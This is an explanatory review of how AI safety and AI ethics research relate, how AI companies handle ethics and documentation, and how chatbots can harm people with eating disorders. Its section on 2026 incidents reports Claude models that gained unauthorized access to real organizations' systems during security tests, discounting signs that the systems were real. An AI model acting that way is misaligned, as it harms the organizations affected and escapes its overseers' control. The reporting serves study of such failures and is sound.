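Their claim that the link between the fields is fragile is even weaker. They found that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people hold most co-authorship networks together, whatever the topic. Better evidence of separation is that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, against 21.5% with shuffled labels.

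The analysis covers only conference papers, so it misses the forums where much of the community described in 2024 develops its ideas. The safety researchers it covers probably also include many with no connection to effective altruism.

### Shared problems and a shared name

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the problems that papers address instead of the people who write them. They gathered 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, 35 laboratories and other organizations, and individual researchers. One of them read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three labels from lists of 60 ethics risks and 56 safety risks. One version of the labeling allowed only labels from the paper's own field, while the other allowed labels from either field, so that an ethics label on a safety paper would indicate an overlap.

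They highlight seven kinds of risk that both fields study, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Winecoff and Bogen had described the benchmark problem as a lack of validity. Even on shared problems, researchers in the two fields often have different goals. Ethics researchers want explanations of a model's decisions so that people can hold someone accountable when the model fails, while safety researchers want them in order to prevent the failure. Their methods differ too. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor the reasoning that models write out before answering, which the ethics papers did not cover.

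Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used software to compare the meaning of abstracts from each field, year by year. The fields became more similar, mainly because safety papers moved closer to the typical ethics paper. This could be a real convergence, though they warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. Their labels also need some caution, because no second reader checked them.

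The two analyses suggest that safety and ethics researchers rarely write together even though they share many problems. This fits the idea of epistemic cultures well, since Knorr Cetina's physicists and biologists also differed in what it took to settle a question. It also suggests that AI ethics has its own epistemic culture, which researchers should study as carefully as that of AI safety.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways of handling the divide: attacking the other side, ignoring it, sharing venues while talking past each other, and "critical bridging", or stating disagreements openly while working together on common problems. They prefer critical bridging, but admit that this may lead them to undervalue confrontation where compromise would weaken the rules for AI.

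A broader definition of AI safety might remove part of the divide. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Work on bias, privacy and misinformation would then qualify. They think that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that in practice the field often reserves the name for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. In philosophers' terms, the broad definition is the manifest concept, which people believe they use, and the narrow one is the operative concept, which guides what they do.

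Their argument is about which concept would be best, so it cannot show how the field behaves. It does explain why the name matters, since a field's boundary affects who gets its grants, whose work students read and whom officials treat as an expert on safety. The 2024 study describes a community that gained much of that authority while working on a narrower set of problems. A wider definition would give AI ethics researchers a claim to some of that authority, but funders would still have to choose between a project on biased hiring and one on deceptive models.

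### The field since 2022

The five researchers began their work in 2022, and AI safety has grown a great deal since then. Ford's article appeared in December 2025, and one reader replied that most of its criticism felt "a few years out of date". The reader wrote that training programs recruited among effective altruists before ChatGPT because most of the interested people were there, but that they now recruit more widely, with one, BlueDot Impact, advertising on LinkedIn. The reader also pointed to the variety of organizations doing the research, including government institutes, startups and universities. Another commenter added that the British government's AI Security Institute had tried hard to involve academics, and that most scholars in MATS, a leading training program, publish at mainstream conferences.

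Some of Ford's own reporting supports them. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and a Harvard researcher told her that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. But a field can admit many more people and still depend on the same few funders, and the newcomers may adopt the views of those who choose them. In comments on a later article, some self-described outsiders complained that safety organizations made people feel crazy or inferior for not expecting doom. These comments and most of the rebuttals are anonymous, so they show what people on each side believe but little about how common their experiences are.

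Transformer's later article, *The AI safety movement needs normies* (April 2026), argued that insularity was still the field's central problem. It cited a survey from about two years earlier in which 17 prominent safety experts named the community's big mistakes, mainly that it was too insular and its arguments were too theoretical. These admissions from insiders carry some weight, although the sample was small and the answers are now old. One reader replied in Transformer that the arguments were no longer too theoretical, because experiments by Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, had since demonstrated the problems that early researchers had warned about.

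The April article also complicates the study's claim of persistent influence. It reports that relying on a few well-connected experts had failed to get the AI industry regulated, and that existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on this risk, had long treated public persuasion as a distraction but have now turned to it, and they met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026. The community's influence may have been strong among officials and companies, where the study looked for it, but weak almost everywhere else.

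### Misaligned behavior in 2026

Ahmed called the community's fears speculative in 2024, when the scenarios she was describing were hypothetical. Some of what safety researchers feared has since happened outside the laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security tests. It had first disclosed three of them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. They were also running without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions, as is standard in such tests.

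Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company's first search, of 141,000 test transcripts, had missed the fourth case, and that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no more cases. Most of those transcripts probably gave a model no opportunity to do anything similar, so the totals do not show how often models overstep when they have the opportunity, which would be more useful to know.

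Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave a Claude model internet access deliberately, rather than through a misconfiguration as in other cases. The model took a series of unauthorized actions. It, too, was running without cybersecurity safeguards.

It is therefore no longer fair to call the idea that capable AI systems may disregard limits while pursuing a task speculative. Forecasts of human extinction are still speculative, because they depend on further assumptions about how capable systems become and whether people could stop them. The incidents don't settle whether the study was right about how field-building and research reinforce each other, since a close community can still be right about the risks. But they are evidence against any suspicion that the AI safety community's concerns were only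 a product of its culture.

The intrusions also fit the concerns of AI ethics. They affected real organizations, and they happened partly because people had set up a test environment badly. In Winecoff's industry experience, such problems are more often organizational than technical, though here both kinds of failure were necessary. If the models had stopped when the evidence suggested that the systems were real, the misconfiguration would have done much less harm.

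It is harder to say what the incidents imply about future danger. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. That conclusion is evidence that the risk is uncertain, not that it is high. The review also concerns automated research, not the kind of behavior seen in the security tests.

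In the review, METR publicly faulted a leading company's reasoning even though it belongs to the close network that Ford described, so shared friends and funders do not rule out serious criticism. But outsiders have to take part of METR's judgment on trust, because it drew on material that Anthropic has not made public. Anthropic has also given METR wide access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation of the four incidents. If researchers from AI ethics had the same access, their findings would help show how far the conclusions depend on who does the investigating.

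## Governance inside AI companies: startups, documentation and chatbot risks

Winecoff's studies of AI companies look at the stage when founders and staff decide what to build, measure and write down. Outside investigators come later and can examine only what a company has already built and recorded.

### Startups and the word "AI"

For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 people from 20 early-stage American startups. Each startup had either raised less than $50 million or not gone past its Series B, usually the second large round of venture capital. They asked which outside pressures shaped how the entrepreneurs defined, described and built AI, and when the entrepreneurs gave in to those pressures. They interpreted the answers using a scheme by the management scholar Christine Oliver, who argued in 1991 that an organization under pressure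 may comply, pretend to comply or openly refuse.

Many of the entrepreneurs cared about scientific rigor, but investors often did not. The entrepreneurs said that "AI" had no precise technical meaning and was "just a buzz word", yet they used it because it attracted investors and clients. One attributed the demand to junior staff at investment firms, who feared having to explain to their boss five years later why they had turned down the next Lyft. Talking about the science could even hurt entrepreneurs, two of whom recalled investors dismissing their technical presentations as "science projects" or "high school projects".

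Accuracy figures caused similar trouble. One interviewee said that outsiders wanted to see 90% or more and did not think about what the number measured. If necessary, the company would switch from top-3 accuracy, which counts an answer as right when it is among the model's three best guesses, to top-5 accuracy. The same model might score 84% on the first measure and 91% on the second. Another entrepreneur had used varied data so that the product would work in more settings. This made the accuracy measurement more valid but hurt the business, because the company looked worse than competitors that had used uniform data.

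Most of the entrepreneurs dealt with this by concealment, in Oliver's sense. They gave outsiders the expected message and, by their own account, kept stricter standards internally. Some refused more openly. One company ignored the usual marketing advice and filled its website with scientific references, because these attracted the right early customers. Others avoided venture capital and raised money from crowds of small investors, who had less power to demand hype or fast growth. But refusing money is easier for founders with other offers, and one interviewee called it a luxury. Winecoff and Watkins point out that women and Black and Latino founders raise less money, so they probably have less freedom to choose investors who share their values.

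Most of the entrepreneurs supported privacy law, and some followed strict privacy practices before any law required them to. But they generally found the Food and Drug Administration's approval process for medical AI expensive and inconsistent, and some looked for gray areas or published results in journals instead. Winecoff and Watkins offer two possible explanations, which their interviews cannot tell apart. People may follow rules that match their values, or they may object to medical approval because it takes money and specialist knowledge, while privacy rules apply much the same way to everyone.

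Winecoff and Watkins suggest that designers of ethics tools could appeal to the entrepreneurs' respect for science. A model that works badly for some groups does not generalize well, so a fairness tool can appeal to people who want good models. The risk is that fairness becomes another number to reach, like the 90% target. Researchers have already borrowed the "80% rule" from American employment law, under which a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of another's is a warning sign. A startup could tune its product to reach 81% and still know little about how the product treats people.

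The study was exploratory, and further interviews could still have produced new ideas on every theme. Winecoff and Watkins also had to take interviewees' claims of internal rigor on trust, although the interviewees had strong reasons to make such claims.

### Enron and the market for audits

Enron listed respect and integrity among its values in its 1998 annual report and collapsed three years later. In *What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron*, published in March 2024, Winecoff (2024) advises AI companies to turn their principles into specific practices, protect internal critics and count work on risk in pay and promotion decisions. She also warns against hiring only from one's own social and professional circles. Her warning came a month before the *First Monday* study and covers more than AI safety. She objects to the media's "cartoonish factions" and says that the communities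 concerned with AI's effects on society can all be insular.

Winecoff's most developed comparison is with financial auditing. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million in 2000, and employees of the two firms celebrated birthdays and went on vacation together. She fears that AI companies will hire similarly friendly assessors, a practice she calls "audit washing". In her interview with the Siegel Family Endowment, she added that a lack of agreed standards could lead to a "race to the bottom". Clients want audits that are good, cheap and fast, but they cannot easily judge quality. They may therefore choose by price and speed, which forces thorough auditors to cut corners or lose business.

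This is a plausible account of a market without standards, but Enron is an awkward example of it. Accounting had detailed professional standards in 2001, and Andersen failed anyway because it had grown too close to the client it was auditing. Besides standards, AI auditors would need independence and access to the company's systems, both of which Winecoff recommends. Enron is also a single case that she chose because it ended in disaster, so it cannot show how many companies have the same habits and never collapse.

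### "Minimum viable ethics"

Winecoff also claims in her article that AI risk teams often lack the authority to make important changes. She had evidence for this from *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), a study with two Princeton colleagues, one of whom, Archana Ahlawat, also worked on the *First Monday* study. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Most were engineers, product managers or researchers. The team wanted to know whether these employees could turn one-off efforts into standard practice, and whether those practices changed products.

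They had some success with the first. At the more advanced companies, product teams had to pass an ethics review before release, as they already did for privacy and security. Ethics staff also built shared tools so they did not have to start over with each product.

Changing products was much harder. One scientist joined a major project three months before launch and learned that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company already had ethics guidelines and release procedures. Another interviewee's team added a fairness metric to the system their company used to compare versions of a product, but could not get anyone to act on it. Measuring a problem rarely interferes with a product team's plans, but fixing it may delay a launch or require new data.

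Ethics staff therefore presented problems as legal risks, quality defects or looming crises. Issues that fit none of these descriptions rarely got attention. The title plays on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. The finding qualifies the startup study's advice to appeal to people's pride in good technical work. That appeal can get a fairness problem fixed, but only if the problem also looks like a technical defect.

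Several interviewees thought product managers should make the final decision because ethics staff did not know enough about the other trade-offs. Ahlawat and colleagues did not interview the product managers, who might have described the same negotiations differently.

### What documentation can do

Some of these ethics staff had to begin by finding out which models their company was using. Records were incomplete, and sometimes a model's developers had left and nobody fully understood it anymore. AI documentation (written records of a dataset, model or system) is supposed to prevent this.

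Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed frameworks for AI documentation and 22 papers with evidence about how documentation works in practice. They selected publications for relevance instead of searching by fixed rules, and acknowledge that other researchers might have reached different conclusions. For 26 of the 37 frameworks, the only test was using them to document an actual or hypothetical system, and four had not been evaluated at all.

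The reviewers identify four ways documentation could improve governance. The most obvious is informing people who did not build the system. A team could use it to check whether a dataset's license allows the planned use, or whether its developers collected the data from a suitable population. In practice, fewer than 30% of public model cards, which are short summaries of a model and its limits, include evaluation results, and some public documentation gives the wrong license. In one study, many non-technical employees who read a model's documentation to assess its risks could not correctly identify the model's basic purpose. Poor incentives explain part of this. The people who write documentation often do not benefit from it, and their promotions depend on products, so they copy old text or leave questions blank.

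Documentation could also help different specialists work together. Employees tend to skim a document and then arrange a meeting, so its main value may be in helping them ask better questions. This works less well when the model comes from another company and employees can't reach its developers.

A third hope is that documentation will make people think about ethics. In one experiment, participants who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. Those without it often noticed the same problems once the researcher asked, but both groups struggled to say what they would do about them. Even a good plan may not be carried out if the person who made it has no authority. An ethnographer found that employees knew racial identity was complicated, but their organization still sorted people into fixed, mutually exclusive categories because business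 demands took priority.

Documentation could improve development in general by making people justify their choices, keeping new staff from repeating failed experiments and giving auditors something to check. The evidence for these benefits is mostly practitioners' opinions. Employees who had to use a separate documentation tool made more mistakes and noted fewer ethical issues than those whose tool fit into their normal work. Mistakes can also spread, since other teams rely on the documentation.

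Winecoff and Bogen concede that little direct evidence links documentation to better governance. There is more evidence for the obstacles, but some of what they cite comes from *Minimum Viable Ethics*, and on those points the two works do not independently confirm each other.

A company that wants to document its systems also faces five design choices:

| Choice | Case for the first option | Case for the second option |
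|---|---|---|
| Standard or customized | People can search and compare records easily | The record can cover risks specific to one system or industry |
| One document or several | One document is easier to maintain | Each group gets information it can understand and use |
| Static or interactive | Everyone sees the same information | Non-experts can learn by trying the model, though too many options may overwhelm them |
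| Short or exhaustive | People are more likely to read and update it | It may cover uses that its authors did not expect |
| Automatic or manual | Software saves time and reduces errors | Writers must think about their decisions and explain them |

The last choice is particularly difficult. Software can record the size of a dataset but not why a team chose it, and investigators often need those reasons. People have to write them by hand, so they are the part of the documentation most likely to go out of date. In early trials of one framework, practitioners needed two to three hours to document a dataset, not counting the time to gather the information. At that rate, documenting 1,000 datasets would take at least 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

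Law can provide some of the missing incentive. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to give some technical documentation to the businesses that build on them, and it requires further documentation for systems it classifies as high-risk. The first requirement helps businesses that cannot ask the original developers. But a general-purpose model's test results may reveal little about a particular product built on it, and documents shared between companies may not reach the public. Employees who document only to comply may also overlook problems that the rules do not mention.

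### Chatbots and eating disorders

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association shut down Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders, after it began to offer weight-loss advice. Tessa originally used only prewritten replies, but its technology supplier replaced them with a generative model without the association's knowledge. In *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman (2025) begin with this case and ask how generative AI could harm people vulnerable to eating disorders, which Winecoff had studied as a psychologist.

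They interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates, whom they found first through their own contacts and then through referrals. They grouped the concerns into seven overlapping categories and asked the experts to comment on a draft. An AI system may:

1. give general diet or health advice that is unsafe for this particular user;
2. encourage disordered behavior;
3. help someone hide symptoms;
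4. create "thinspiration", material that idealizes thinness or extreme dieting;
5. reinforce negative beliefs about oneself or harmful comparisons with others;
6. direct too much attention to the body;
7. repeat stereotypes about who gets eating disorders.

Existing safeguards mostly screen for openly harmful material, and many classification schemes place eating disorders under "self-harm". An early safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons explicitly left out dieting advice and negative body image, although both are known risk factors for eating disorders. The benchmark therefore had a validity problem, because a model could score well on it even though the test missed much of what worries clinicians.

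The same answer can also help one person and harm another. The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft said that a chatbot's advice might fit general guidelines but be "just wrong for this population." Clinicians use tone, body language and a patient's history to judge why someone is asking about food, and they may respond to the underlying worry instead of answering the question. A chatbot usually lacks those cues and answers what the user typed. Fitzsimmons-Craft described an earlier rule-based chatbot that asked users to name something they appreciated about themselves and praised any answer. Clinicians who read the conversations found that some users' answers were signs of illness, and the team changed the design.

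Stricter filters would not solve this. On social media, moderators who remove too much material about eating disorders also remove posts that help people recover. Some harm may build up over many conversations that each look innocent, and a company could detect it only by storing more personal data and tracking users' emotions with unreliable technology. The experts disagreed about whether weight-loss advice ever does more good than harm, so even a careful evaluator would have to choose which experts to follow.

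Winecoff and Klyman did not interview people about their own eating disorders, partly because discussing harmful AI conversations might distress them. They also did not systematically test any AI system. Their categories describe what to look for but don't measure how often it happens.

### Testing the risks

Two evaluations from 2026 begin to answer that question. For *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) wrote 11,712 prompts for three small, older open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each prompt combined some background with a request, and either part could be neutral or risky. The models reacted more to the background than to the request. When only the request was risky, they fully refused between 0% and 16% of the time. When only the background was risky, usually because it disclosed an eating disorder or misled the model about the purpose of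 the question, they refused between 46% and 94% of the time.

A clinician on the team rated 268 of the replies. She judged every full refusal safe, but found unsafe advice in some answers to entirely neutral prompts. The share of these answers with unsafe advice ranged from 4% for one model to 32% for another, though each percentage is based on fewer than 25 replies. Pucci and colleagues report that 44.7% of replies were safe overall, but their breakdown by model implies a figure above 47%. The lower figure may cover only replies that gave advice.

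Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) based their test in *Safer for Whom?* on the seven categories. They gave three newer open-weight models 97 real questions from an online eating disorder forum. Each model answered every question once with no biography of the user and 16 times with short invented ones that varied the user's race, gender and body mass index (BMI). Anthropic's Claude then graded each answer in all seven categories, giving two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high. An answer with five low ratings, one medium and one high gets 11 of 14 points, or 79%.

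High-risk answers were about twice as common without a biography, which suggests the models often missed signs of illness in the question itself. When a biography mentioned an eating disorder, average scores rose by 10 to 14 percentage points. The models did best at not helping users hide symptoms and worst at avoiding general advice and encouragement of disordered behavior. They therefore handled an obvious danger better than the subtle ones the experts had described.

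Their answers were also safer for some users than for others. In two of the models, answers to users with a low BMI scored about 15 points higher than answers to users with a high BMI, and in the third they scored 25 points higher. Women and white users also got safer answers, though those gaps were mostly under five points. Some extra caution toward very thin users may be medically reasonable, but people of any size can have a severe eating disorder. Sharon Maxwell, one of the experts in the earlier study, said that advice to lose weight had helped leave her eating disorder undiagnosed for 19 years.

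A clinician who rated a sample of the answers agreed with Claude's rating 74% of the time. Claude rated the risk lower than she did in 18% of cases and higher in 7%, so the models may be less safe than their scores suggest. She and Claude agreed least about stereotypes, the only category in which scores fell when users disclosed an eating disorder, so that result is among the least certain. She also rated the answers without seeing the questions, which Claude had seen. Because every question came from an eating disorder forum, a model that treated all its users as if they had an eating disorder would do well on the test, but it would annoy or stigmatize many users who don't have one.

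The two evaluations' findings on refusals are hard to compare because the teams used different models, questions and definitions. Wang and colleagues found refusals in only 0.04% of answers, but they counted only flat refusals that did not engage with the user. Pucci's team also counted replies that declined to give advice and referred the user to a specialist organization. Neither team tested the leading commercial chatbots or conversations longer than one exchange.

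Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) also used real forum posts in *Generative AI for eating disorders*, comparing AI replies with those of human peers. As Wang's team summarizes the study, a clinical review found that some AI replies reinforced disordered behavior or gave overgeneralized health advice. This finding, reached by a different method, supports the concerns of Winecoff and Klyman's experts.

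The evidence is more encouraging for tools that specialists design for this purpose. Jacobson, Lampe and Fitzsimmons-Craft (2025), in *From Skepticism to Support*, report that AI programs developed by experts can effectively support people at risk, while general-purpose systems often produce harmful content. Fitzsimmons-Craft also worked on *Safer for Whom?* and was one of Winecoff and Klyman's 15 experts, so these sources are not fully independent. The distinction also depends on the specialized tool staying as its designers tested it. Tessa's supplier changed the software after people had come to trust it, and a clinical trial of the old version would not have revealed problems in the new one.
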